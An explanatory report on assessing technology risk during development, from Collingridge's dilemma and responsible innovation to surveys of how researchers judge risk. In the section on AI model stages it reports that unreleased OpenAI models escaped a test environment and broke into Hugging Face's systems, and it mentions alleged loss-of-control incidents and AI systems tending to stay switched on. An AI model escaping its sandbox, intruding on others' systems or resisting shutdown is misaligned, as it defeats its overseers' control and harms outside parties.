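# Safety and ethics assessment alongside technology development, and the role of internal red teams

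## Assessing risk while the work is under way

Some research teams study the safety and ethics of a technology while they are still building it. At the Technical University of Munich, engineers have been developing PhysioMio, a wearable device for stroke rehabilitation whose sensors detect muscle activity. Ethicists joined the developers before there was a finished product and gathered the views of patients and physical therapists on how such a device might affect the relationship between them. *Implications for Care Relationships in Technology-Supported Stroke Rehabilitation* explains that the ethicists started early because they wanted these views to shape the device.

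Parallel assessment means studying a project's risks and ethics while the project is under way, so that the findings can change it. The word "parallel" comes from bioethics, where Jongsma and Bredenoord (2020), in *Ethics parallel research*, use it for guidance given during development and in contact with the developers, rather than from a distance or after the technology is finished. They also want this guidance to cover more than physical danger. "Hard" impacts are costs and risks, which people can usually count. "Soft" impacts, the subject of the Munich interviews, are changes in such things as autonomy, identity and personal relations. The assessor may be a member of the team, another employee of the same organisation, or an outsider with enough access.

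### How it differs from approval, testing, audit and regulation

Ethics boards approve studies before they start, and they look mainly at the people who take part. In the United States, they weigh the risks to those people against the expected benefits and the importance of the knowledge, but leave aside the long-range effects that applying the knowledge might have. A board can therefore properly approve an experiment that is safe for every volunteer but leads to a dangerous technology. Members of POSSIBL, a large synthetic-biology consortium, complain in *Imagining an ethics for synthetic biology* that ethics in biotechnology often goes no further than dossiers and approval committees, among scientists who do not take it very seriously but do fear bans.

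Some projects also change too much for one approval to cover them. Jongsma and Bredenoord give the example of biobanks that store organoids, which are small tissues grown from human cells, for future research and treatment. The tissue can keep growing without limit, laboratories exchange it, and companies have a commercial interest in it. Donors cannot give informed consent to uses that nobody has thought of yet, and a committee cannot review them. One alternative is "consent for governance", in which the donor agrees to how the biobank is run and the biobank takes on continuing duties of privacy, oversight, benefit sharing and donor involvement.

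Product testing comes at the end of a project, when testers receive a finished or nearly finished product and find out whether it works and whether it hurts anyone. They may well discover a serious fault, but by then the builders have settled the design. An auditor compares an organisation's records and conduct with an existing standard and reports to a board, a regulator or the public. Audits help show whether people followed the rules, but they are less useful when the technology is so new that nobody has written the right rules yet.

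Government regulation has the force of law, which parallel assessment by itself lacks, though a law can require a company to assess its risks as it works. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, keeps separate documents for the two. Its Frontier Governance Framework explains how it meets California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act, while its Preparedness Framework also covers internal practices that go beyond the law. Legal control often comes after an incident, when a court can penalise the company but cannot change the work that led to it. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, spoke of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

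### Collingridge's dilemma

The case for assessing risk during development starts from a timing problem that David Collingridge of the University of Aston described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). As Croy (1996) reconstructs the argument in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, people can avoid a technology's harmful effects only if someone knows that it has or will have them and it is still possible to change the technology. These two conditions seldom hold at the same time. "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen," Collingridge wrote, in a passage quoted in Equitable Growth's *In-use and emerging technologies*. By the time the need is plain, change has become slow and expensive.

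His example was the car. In 1908 engineers could easily have changed its design, but nobody could have foreseen air pollution on a modern scale or the effects of lead in petrol. Everybody can see these effects today, but the car is now very hard to change because other technologies have grown up around it, and many of them would have to change too. *Social Control of Technological Risks* points out that many effects appear only after people have turned a technology into products, used those products in large numbers and built social and economic life around them.

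Collingridge had little hope of better forecasts, so he advised developers to prefer decisions that are easy to correct, where mistakes can be discovered quickly and cheaply and undone at small cost. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, highlight his other recommendations, including keeping several technical options open and choosing designs that tolerate error. A system of many small units, for instance, is easier to adjust than one that depends on a few very large ones.

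Croy objects that making a technology easy to correct costs money. A developer who can foresee nothing cannot tell how much to spend on this, or which faults to guard against. In 1908, for example, nobody could have said how much to spend on monitoring air pollution. But Croy argues that developers are not usually this ignorant, because predictions improve gradually. Someone planning an electric car in 1990 could predict far more about its consequences than car makers could about theirs in 1908.

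If Croy is right about that, the dilemma favours assessment during the work. If a fault first becomes visible halfway through a project, a review at the start will miss it, and a review at the end will catch it when it is hardest to correct. An assessor who is there throughout can catch it at about the time it becomes visible, before it gets harder to correct. But if a harm appears only once millions of people use a product, an assessor in the laboratory will probably miss it however early the assessment begins. Jongsma and Bredenoord concede that meaningful guidance is very difficult in the early stages, and that ethicists will have to learn when to join a project and when to leave it.

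In *Real-time technology assessment*, Guston and Sarewitz (2002) argue that it is a mistake to demand prediction. Nobody can forecast an individual hurricane far ahead, yet building codes and emergency plans greatly reduce the damage. People can act in small steps and adjust, provided somebody monitors the results. The United States Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, which ran from 1974 to 1995, and institutions like it advised legislators and were separate from the laboratories. Guston and Sarewitz wanted social scientists to work with the researchers from the outset.

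Guston and Sarewitz sketched how this might work for a speculative nanotechnology idea, in which engineers would release tiny porous crystals into dirty air to capture pollutants. Assessors would look for instructive cases among earlier technologies, map which laboratories were doing what, and follow public attitudes. They would then write a scenario of the likely effects and bring researchers and lay people together to revise it. Someone would presumably ask what happens when people breathe in the crystals. The researchers might then pursue a different design or application, and the assessors would record whether they did. Guston and Sarewitz treated the idea that such discussions change researchers' choices as a hypothesis to test.

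### Responsible research and innovation

In Europe a similar idea became research policy under the name responsible research and innovation. Owen, von Schomberg and Macnaghten (2021), in *An unfinished journey?*, trace it to a European Commission workshop in Brussels in May 2011, where few if any delegates had heard the term before. The idea grew out of public distrust after BSE ("mad cow disease") and the dispute over genetically modified food, and out of dissatisfaction with an older style of ethics programme that had begun with human genome research. In 2013 a British framework by Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten gave the idea the four parts it is now best known for: anticipation, reflexivity, inclusion and responsiveness.

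Anticipation means exploring what a technology might do, intended or not, without claiming to predict it. For the pollution crystals, that would include asking where they end up after they have cleaned the air. Reflexivity means that researchers examine their own purposes and assumptions, such as the assumption that adding a substance to the air is a good way to clean it. Genus and Stirling insist that this must be a public practice, which codes of conduct can support, as well as a private one. Inclusion brings in people from outside the field, among them those who would breathe the air. Responsiveness is the capacity to change the direction or pace of the work in light of the other three, which a project could do thoroughly without changing its plans. It corresponds to the "route" in the definition of parallel assessment.

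The Commission's policy on responsible innovation was narrower than the original idea. According to Owen and colleagues, who were close to these events, the Commission came to treat responsible innovation as a set of five "keys": gender, open access, science communication, ethics and public engagement. These mostly reflected the headings of an existing work programme. A sixth key, governance, was dropped because it seemed too hard to implement. Genus and Stirling see a wider danger that people will focus on how to carry out a chosen path of innovation and think too little about whether to choose it. The older style of programme has also returned. Ryan and Blok (2023), in *Stop re-inventing the wheel*, counted 23 Dutch laboratories for the ethical, legal and social aspects of AI, and were puzzled that the initiative did not refer to the literature on responsible innovation.

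### From training to release: the stages of an AI model

Many of the most recent cases come from companies that build frontier models, which are among the most capable AI models of their time. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides the life of such a model into research, internal deployment and external deployment.

Training is part of the research stage. The developer first adjusts the model's internal numbers so that it predicts text and other data, then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. Engineers save and test copies of the model, called checkpoints, during training. The developer knows least about how the model will behave at this stage, so OpenAI relies heavily on monitoring and on sandboxes, which are computing environments that restrict what the model can reach.

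In internal deployment, the company's own employees use the model for practical work, often before the public has heard of it. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that OpenAI's staff may then connect the model to the messaging service Slack, code repositories, internal infrastructure and more of the internet. External deployment, or release, makes the model available to people and organisations outside the company. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model advances from one stage to the next. Engineers in other fields call such a checkpoint a stage gate.

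An AI model can be dangerous before its release, and a tester who saw only the released product would discover such dangers late. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it had not released had escaped from a test environment and broken into another company's systems, those of Hugging Face. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* adds two further reasons for concern. Researchers often work with versions that lack the safeguards of the public ones. Models also help to build their successors. Anthropic, a rival developer, reported in June 2026 that its Claude models wrote over 80% of its internal code. A model with a hidden fault could therefore spoil the experiments that its developers run on the next one.

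### The argument in four premises

The case for parallel assessment rests on four premises about how people and organisations behave. The sections that follow examine the evidence for and against each one.

1. People who build a technology tend to under-weight its risks. To under-weight a risk is to give a harm less probability, or less influence on a decision, than the available evidence supports. An engineer might think an accident less likely than the record suggests, or might estimate the odds correctly and then press on regardless. The premise concerns people engaged in capability work, the research and engineering that aims to make a technology do more. Bonta's accusation against OpenAI is of this kind: he says that its internal culture puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety.

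2. Assessors close to the work learn things in time that outsiders learn late. General principles for AI in health care already exist, as *Ethical Design of Data-Driven Decision Support Tools for Improving Cancer Care* observes, and the difficulty lies in applying them and making trade-offs inside a particular project. OpenAI gave a comparable reason for opening its laboratories to four outside evaluators in November 2026. They may receive checkpoints, source code and training data, and may talk to the engineers, which OpenAI expects will help them uncover failures that it had not anticipated, ITPro reported.

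3. Assigned opponents find faults that supporters miss. Someone who wants a plan to succeed looks for ways to make it work. A red team, a group whose assignment is to attack a plan, system or argument, looks for ways to make it fail, and its members need not dislike the plan in order to do so.

4. The findings change decisions. They might delay a project, alter its design or end it. In August 2026, as Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported, OpenAI paused two weeks of reinforcement learning, kept its largest planned run on hold and began to build safeguards in earlier. It had concluded that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached a critical level of skill at cyberattacks, and the Hugging Face breach had happened only weeks before. To credit an assessment with a change like this, one would have to show that the company would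 otherwise have gone ahead.

The argument depends on some of these more than others. If builders weighed risks correctly, they would have less need for anyone to check them. If outsiders could learn as much as insiders, and as early, an auditor or a regulator could do the job with more independence. Parallel assessment could probably work without assigned opponents, since the ethicists in Munich worked as the developers' collaborators. But it must affect decisions. Otherwise, a project with overconfident builders would be as dangerous as before, even with well-placed assessors and a skilful red team.

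## Do researchers under-weight the risks of their own work?

Premise 1 was that people who build a technology tend to under-weight its risks. This could mean any of three things, each of which needs different evidence.

The mildest version of the claim is that researchers think a harm is less likely than other people do. A survey can test this by asking both groups the same question. But a difference would not prove that researchers under-weight the risk, because the other group may be overestimating it.

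A stronger claim is that researchers think a harm is less likely than the evidence suggests. To show this, a critic needs something to compare their estimate with, such as a count of how often the harm later happened or a better measurement of what they were estimating. For human extinction, nobody will ever have such a count, so the critic has to find a fault in the reasoning instead.

Researchers may also estimate a risk correctly but let it have little effect on what they do. Establishing this requires the record of a decision rather than an opinion survey. The record must show what the people involved believed at the time and what they did, and there must be some reason to think that anyone who took the belief seriously would have acted differently.

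### Toxicologists and nuclear scientists

Some of the most detailed surveys come from toxicology. In a 1992 study, summarized in *Intuitive Toxicology*, Nancy Kraus, Torbjörn Malmfors and Paul Slovic questioned 170 members of the US Society of Toxicology and 262 residents of Portland, Oregon. The toxicologists were much less worried about chemicals than the residents were. A Canadian survey by Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues, reported in *Intuitive Toxicology II*, had a similar result. On 36 of the 38 items, members of the public were more likely than toxicologists to answer "high risk".

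Much of this gap probably reflects a mistake by the public. Fewer than half of the Portland residents recognised that exposure to a carcinogen does not make a person likely to get cancer. Toxicologists know that the dose matters, so comparing them with one another is more informative. The table shows the share of toxicologists, by employer, who agreed with two statements. Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues (1996), in *Evaluating Chemical Risks*, report the American figures from Kraus's study and the British figures from their own survey of 312 members of the British Toxicology Society.

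| Statement | Industry | Universities | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chemical that causes cancer in animals will cause it in humans (US) | 22% | 48.9% | 52.7% |
| The same statement (Britain) | 29.7% | 39.3% | 35.2% |
| An animal's reaction to a chemical reliably predicts a human's (Britain) | 51.7% | 36.9% | 50.0% |

British toxicologists in industry generally trusted animal tests more than their university colleagues did. But when a test showed cancer, their agreement that it was reliable fell by 22 percentage points, while academics' agreement rose slightly. Neil and her colleagues had noticed the same reversal in the United States and called the difference between employers an "affiliation bias". It does look like bias, since the industry toxicologists trusted the tests less when the results could be bad for their employers.

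These answers may have a more innocent explanation, though. In Britain 85.5% of the toxicologists agreed that animal cancer studies overestimate the danger to people because some effects occur only at high doses. Anyone who believes this can consistently trust animal tests in general and discount the ones that find cancer. Government toxicologists have no chemicals to sell, yet their agreement fell by almost 15 points. The groups also differed in their share of women, who rated nearly every hazard higher than men did and made up 38.1% of the university respondents but only 22.9% of those in industry. Slovic and colleagues concluded that sorting out the causes would take further research. No one checked the answers against human cancer cases, so the surveys don't show whether industry was too calm or the universities too alarmed.

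Scientists' views of nuclear risk also seem to depend on their employer. Barke and Jenkins-Smith (1993), in *Politics and Scientific Expertise*, surveyed 1,011 scientists and engineers. Life scientists saw greater risks in nuclear energy and nuclear waste than physicists, chemists and engineers did. Whatever their field, scientists at universities and in state and local government saw greater risks than those who worked as business consultants, in private research laboratories or for organisations of the federal government, which was responsible for disposing of the most dangerous waste.

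The disciplines may differ because physicists and engineers, who are closer to the technology, have grown too comfortable with it, or because they know more about how to contain the waste, while life scientists know more about what radiation does to living things. Slovic argues in *Trust, emotion, sex, politics, and science* that values and worldviews influence scientists' judgements of risk particularly when they work at the limits of their expertise. Almost everyone who assesses nuclear waste is working at those limits, since its safety depends on geology, engineering and biology over thousands of years.

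### When scientists worry more than the public

People who work closely with a technology sometimes worry more than the public about some of its risks. Scheufele, Corley and colleagues (2007), in *Scientists worry about some risks more than the public*, asked 363 leading American nanotechnology researchers and 1,015 American adults the same questions about nanotechnology. The public worried more about five of the seven harms, including loss of privacy, loss of jobs and an arms race, but the researchers worried more about pollution and new health problems. More than 30% of the researchers expressed concern about health, compared with 20% of the public, according to Patheos' *Nanotech* (2007).

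These were the harms the researchers were best placed to understand. Dietram Scheufele explained that they were saying nobody had done the research, not that nanotechnology was dangerous. Scientists had been discussing this gap for some time, while newspapers mostly ignored it, so the public had little reason to worry. The researchers still expected more benefits than the public did, and may have been too optimistic about privacy or jobs. But the result counts against any general rule that insiders see less danger than outsiders.

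### Physicists' error bars

Surveys of this kind have no right answers, but physicists' estimates of their own errors can often be checked. Physicists usually publish a measurement with a range in which they expect the true value to lie, and later experiments with better instruments often show whether it did. Henrion and Fischhoff (1986), in *Assessing uncertainty in physical constants*, examined old measurements and recommended values and found that the reported uncertainties consistently understated the actual errors.

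A range meant to hold the true value 98% of the time should miss it 2% of the time. Physicists' ranges missed more often than that in a study reported by the blog Overcoming Bias. Of 306 estimates of particle properties, 7% missed. In seven other sets of 14 to 40 estimates each, between 7% and 57% missed, with a median of 14%.

This is good evidence that experts can be more confident than their evidence supports, even in a field with excellent data and no obvious reason to prefer one answer. It doesn't show that they underestimate danger, since a physicist whose error bars are too narrow may have an estimate that is too high as easily as too low. The finding becomes relevant to safety when someone calculates that a disaster is nearly impossible. If they are too confident in that calculation, the disaster is probably more likely than they think.

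### What AI researchers expect

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), the best-known survey of AI researchers, questioned 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues. One question asked how likely it was that future advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The 1,321 answers had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, and the middle 90% ranged from 0% to 70% (Kauk, 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*).

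As a group, these researchers do not dismiss the danger, but their estimates vary so widely that many must be far too high or far too low. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suggested that the survey may have leaned towards alarm. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, object that the survey question treats researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, and that asking for one probability hides how uncertain they are.

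In the summer of 2024, O'Donovan and colleagues ran a larger survey of researchers who had published AI papers. They invited almost 100,000 and received 4,260 usable responses. Only 9% thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 28% in a 2023 survey of the British public. The gap came mostly from different views of the benefits. Fewer than 1% of the researchers, but 36% of the public, thought AI could not have a positive effect on people's lives. When asked about harms, both groups put disinformation, use of data without consent and cybercrime at the top.

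The researchers also named their greatest worry about AI. Malicious use was the most common answer, at 11%, and only 3% named existential risk. This is compatible with the median of 5% in the earlier survey, because a person can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about fraud, which is already happening. Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% was about the same in universities and in industry, so there was no affiliation effect on this question like the one in toxicology.

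In a newer survey, experts were more worried than the public. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked people in May and June 2026 how likely it was that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median answer was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting contests) and 35% among the public. But most of these experts may not build AI. An earlier round of the same panel, described in LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), included 277 experts, of whom 60 were economists and 97 worked at policy think tanks.

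The Forecasting Research Institute has also checked some predictions. In 2022 it asked 169 specialists and superforecasters about threats to humanity and about nearer events, and by 2025 it knew the outcomes of 38 questions. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated AI progress. Specialists had given an average probability of 24.6% to the progress that occurred on four tests, and superforecasters 9.7%. Both groups had also thought that an AI was unlikely to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025.

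On climate technology, the superforecasters were more accurate. Specialists expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. Specialists expected more of the technology than superforecasters did in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on carbon capture. Low expectations of AI are themselves a concern for risk assessment, because people are unlikely to prepare for the dangers of a capability they do not expect. But accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with people's estimates of existential risk, so we cannot use it to decide which of those estimates to trust.

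None of this shows how far researchers act on their estimates. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 77% prioritized designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over directly pursuing human-level AI. Respondents could give that answer without changing how they work. Someone who gives extinction a 5% chance and goes on working in AI may be ignoring their own estimate, or they may think that the benefits justify the risk, that their own work makes AI safer, or that somebody else would do it anyway.

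### Does worry follow from knowledge?

The researchers who worry least may not have read the arguments. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tested this idea by surveying 111 AI experts, about a tenth of those invited. Respondents rated their familiarity with several AI safety terms, including "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on. About 63% had never heard of it or had heard only the name.

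People who knew the term were less likely to think that others overstate the catastrophic risks of AI. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in the answers. Some comparisons showed a larger difference. For example, 15% of those familiar with "scalable oversight", meaning ways to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors, agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the rest.

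Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the safety literature than from disagreement with it, but the correlation cannot show that. People who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers, so the worry may come first. About ten of the respondents were safety researchers, mostly recruited through the fellowship that funded the survey. They know the vocabulary from their work, and the sample is so small that they alone could account for much of the weak correlation.

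A sceptic could use the same reasoning to argue that people fear AI because they do not know how it works, since the most concerned respondents were slightly less familiar with ordinary machine learning. Field also ran an experiment, which is better evidence about causes than a correlation. Each respondent read one of four short texts, three of them warnings about technology and one an ordinary news article, and then answered again. Their answers hardly changed. A few minutes' reading is a weak test, and only 87 people reached this stage, but the result does not support the idea that ignorance explains the lack of worry.

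In Field's survey, respondents from industry agreed more than academics or safety researchers that people overstate catastrophic risks. Yet they also disagreed most with the statement that safety work slows progress and wastes time. Fewer than twenty respondents were from industry, so this is only a hint that people who doubt catastrophic risks may still favour precautions.

### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

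Unlike surveys, historical cases show decisions that researchers made. They are not a fair sample, however, because people remember when researchers raised an alarm, while a risk that everyone ignored and that never materialised leaves little trace. The cases below therefore probably make researchers look more careful than they are.

In the summer of 1942, Edward Teller told a small group of physicists planning the atomic bomb at Berkeley that its heat might set off nuclear reactions in the air. If fusing nitrogen nuclei released enough energy to make their neighbours fuse too, the reaction might spread around the world. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the meeting, thought this serious enough to travel to see Arthur Compton, his superior in the project. Hans Bethe soon found weaknesses in Teller's assumptions, and the work continued.

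The fullest surviving calculation is report LA-602, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller. They compared the energy that heated air would gain from nitrogen reactions with the energy it would lose as radiation at each temperature. If the losses are larger, the air cools and the reaction dies out. The physicists deliberately assumed that nitrogen reacts very readily, and still found that losses exceeded gains at every temperature. The margin was smallest, with losses about 1.6 times gains, at temperatures far higher than the bombs of the time could produce in a large enough volume of air, and they expected a further effect to widen it. They still called for more work, because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

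LA-602 is dated August 1946, a year after the first test, so it cannot have informed the decision to go ahead with that test. The physicists relied on earlier calculations, about which historians know less. LA-602 gives no probability of ignition, and the famous figure of "three in a million" comes from an article that the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959 after interviewing Compton. In Buck's account, Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and the calculations put it slightly lower. Bethe rejected this in 1976, writing that there had never been such a probability because ignition was simply impossible.

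If Buck reported Compton accurately, the project had an explicit limit on the risk it would accept. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths, not counting the loss of all later generations. That limit may seem too generous, but a project leader who sets one has given the risk some influence on the decision. If Bethe was right, the project had no limit because there was no such risk.

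As an estimate of the danger, the physicists' answer has held up. Far larger bombs have exploded since, and the air has not burned. What they could reasonably have believed in 1945 is a different matter, and here the overconfident error bars are relevant. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg pointed out in *Probing the Improbable* (2010) that a calculation may itself be flawed:

P(disaster) = P(disaster if the calculation is sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

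Suppose a sound calculation would rule out the disaster entirely, making the first product zero. Suppose also, using invented figures, that one such calculation in a thousand is seriously flawed, and that a flawed one leaves a 1% chance of disaster. The total risk is then one in 100,000, more than three times Compton's supposed limit. Nuclear physicists did make serious mistakes. American weapons designers expected the Castle Bravo test of 1954 to yield about 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had wrongly treated one form of lithium as almost inert. The fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat.

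So the physicists took the risk seriously and, as far as anyone can tell, estimated it correctly. But they can be faulted for letting only insiders check the estimate. Because the project was secret, nobody outside it could look for errors, even though their lives depended on the argument being right.

### Recombinant DNA

Biologists in the 1970s appear to have erred on the side of caution. In 1971 Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into a type of bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus could cause tumours in rodents. Robert Pollack, a cancer researcher at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, telephoned him to object, and after further discussion Berg put off the experiment. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues, several of whom had helped develop the new methods for joining DNA from different organisms, published a letter asking scientists everywhere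 to postpone certain experiments until someone had assessed the hazards.

The pause lasted until February 1975, when about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions matched to its estimated danger, while the most hazardous experiments should wait. The US National Institutes of Health issued similar guidelines in 1976 and began to relax them within a few years, as evidence of safety accumulated. Laboratories have since done millions of such experiments without any known harm to public health. James Watson, who had signed the letter, soon said publicly that he regretted it.

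This case fits poorly with the idea that researchers under-weight the risks of their own work. The people with most to gain from the new methods asked for the pause, and the danger proved smaller than they had feared. They did not necessarily over-weight the risk, since in 1974 they had almost no evidence either way and a delay of some months would do little harm. The work behind the later safety record was also done under precautions, at least in the early years.

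The Asilomar organisers kept the discussion to laboratory safety and left out biological weapons and the genetic alteration of human beings. The scientists therefore gave much more weight to accidents in their own laboratories, which they could prevent, than to what other people might do with their methods. At about that time, the Soviet Union was expanding a secret biological weapons programme that later used genetic engineering.

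### Mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules of life exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand, and living things consistently use one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. Nobody has made one, but chemists have made some of its molecules, which may be useful in medicine because the body breaks them down slowly. Some researchers had a long-term goal of making a whole mirror cell.

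In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* against building mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural bacteria. Immune defences recognise microbes largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might not detect a mirror bacterium. The natural enemies that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not control it either. In the worst case, it could spread through people, animals, plants and the wider environment. The group also published a technical report of about 300 pages and estimated that creating such an organism was at least a decade away. They recommended that nobody make one without compelling evidence that it would be safe, and that funders refuse to support the attempt.

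One of the 38 was Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, who had been working towards a mirror cell and gave it up after studying the risks. Her change of mind suggests that she and others had under-weighted those risks before. The general worry had been public since at least 2010, when the magazine *Wired* ran an article under a headline suggesting that mirror cells might "kill us all". The detailed assessment came only when people who knew how to build cells worked through the question with immunologists, ecologists and specialists in plant disease. No one field held all the relevant evidence, and the researchers who wanted to build the cell had no particular reason to collect it.

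Critics reply that the warning is premature or too confident. Ting Zhu of Westlake University in China, whose laboratory makes mirror-image molecules, argued in *Nature* in 2025 that a complete mirror organism is still very distant and that fear of it should not hold back useful work on the molecules. Others doubt that a mirror bacterium could find enough food in a world made of molecules of the opposite form. The 38 scientists had considered this objection and thought the bacterium might well find enough. Nobody can settle the matter by building the organism, so both sides have to argue from partial experiments and theory, as the physicists did in 1945.

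The warning has had some effect. Scientists met in Paris and Manchester in 2025 to discuss which of the earlier steps should also be off limits, and they did not fully agree. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a worldwide moratorium on making mirror cells. In January 2026 the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* named mirror life among the dangers behind its decision to move its Doomsday Clock closer to midnight. Researchers have lost fairly little by stopping so far, because a mirror cell was a distant prospect, no company depended on selling one, and chemists could go on working with the separate molecules.

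## Why eagerness and competition lower estimates of risk

Unlike the biologists who gave up on mirror cells, many researchers would lose a great deal by stopping. They may have put years into a project, or expect a rival to finish it if they don't, and these pressures can distort how they judge its dangers. A dangerous project may also go ahead when everyone has judged it honestly, because the most optimistic team acts first or because a team that held back would lose to a rival. A second reviewer may correct a biased judgment, but will not slow down a team that has judged the danger correctly and is racing anyway.

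### Wanting a particular answer

Psychologists call it motivated reasoning when a person's wishes affect their conclusions. Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, distinguished between accuracy goals, where someone wants the right answer whatever it is, and directional goals, where they want a particular answer. People with a directional goal still try to build a case that would persuade a neutral observer, and they search their memory for facts and rules that support it. They do not notice that a different wish would have led them to different facts. If they cannot build a plausible case, they usually accept the unwelcome conclusion.

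An engineer who wants a test to go ahead might accept a reassuring result at once but question the instruments and sample size behind an alarming one. The questions may be fair, but asking them only about the alarming result makes the risk look lower than it is.

In 1979 Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave supporters and opponents of capital punishment two studies, one finding that it deterred crime and one finding that it did not. Both groups were more critical of the methods in the study that contradicted their view, and their opinions moved further apart. This doesn't prove that their wishes were the cause. Someone who has long believed that executions deter crime has some reason to doubt a study that finds otherwise, whatever they want to be true.

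Kunda tried to separate wishes from earlier beliefs by having men and women read an article that said caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than women who consumed little. Among men, consumption made no difference, although they had presumably heard much the same about caffeine before. The women's doubts also disappeared when the article described the health risks as minor. These results fit a wish not to be in danger better than a difference in earlier beliefs.

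Coffee drinkers differ considerably from scientists judging their own work. In *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025) suggest that the effect is strongest when a belief is central to a person's identity, so it would probably appear in scientists' beliefs about their life's work. They also warn that researchers still lack an agreed way to distinguish motivated reasoning from other sources of bias.

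*Bias in Science* (May, 2021) cites a comparison of large trials of heart disease treatments, mostly funded by the US National Institutes of Health. Before 2000, 57% reported that the treatment had an effect. From 2000, investigators had to register their plans publicly before collecting data, and the figure fell to 8%. Earlier investigators could measure many outcomes and report the most favourable. The drop may have other causes too, such as improvements in existing care that made it harder for new treatments to do better. These investigators were overstating benefits, which is not quite the same as understating harms, but the same freedom to choose among outcomes would let a researcher who hopes for a safe result find one.

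### Liking the technology

Liking a technology can make it seem less risky, even when nobody is arguing about the evidence. *The affect heuristic* (Slovic, Finucane and colleagues, 2007) uses "affect" to mean the sense, conscious or not, that something is good or bad. People who rely on the affect heuristic judge risks by this feeling because that is easier than weighing the facts. They judge benefits the same way, so they tend to rate things they like as both useful and safe.

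In reality, risk and benefit probably rise together, if anything, because societies tend to ban things that are both dangerous and useless. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, ran two experiments to find out why people instead rate riskier things as less beneficial.

In the first study, 54 psychology students in Western Australia rated the risks and benefits of 23 items, including bicycles, pesticides and nuclear power plants. About half of them had only 5.2 seconds for each answer, so that they would rely more on feeling. The correlation across students between an item's rated risk and benefit averaged −0.12 without time pressure and −0.37 with it. For alcohol, the correlation went from 0.07 to −0.71. When Finucane and colleagues instead correlated each student's own ratings across the items, the difference was smaller (−0.33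 without time pressure and −0.45 with it) and could fairly easily have been due to chance.

The second experiment gave more than 200 University of Oregon students information about either the risks or the benefits of a technology, but not both. Among those who read that nuclear power had a good safety record, the average rating of its risk fell from 7.48 to 6.61 on a ten-point scale, and the average rating of its benefits rose from 5.25 to 6.02. Across three technologies, though, the text changed the rating it was meant to change in only half of the trials. In 45% of those successful trials, the other rating moved as predicted, and in 23% it moved against the prediction.

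A much larger replication of the second experiment, with 1,552 people in Britain and the United States, mostly succeeded. In *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022) found that reading about a technology's high benefits lowered people's ratings of its risk by 0.62 points on the ten-point scale. One would expect the same effect in a researcher who spends every day thinking about what a technology could do for people. However, reading that the benefits were low did not raise the risk ratings, and Efendic and colleagues mention one earlier study that did not find the link between risk and benefit.

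Efendic and colleagues did not repeat the experiment on time pressure, so its result rests mainly on the 54 Australian students. A study of a different task, *Does Time Pressure Alter the Affect Gap in Risky Choice?*, found that time pressure did not widen the difference between people's emotional and unemotional choices. Neither version of the second experiment established that feelings cause the link. Efendic and colleagues point out that people may simply take "risky" to mean bad and "beneficial" to mean good.

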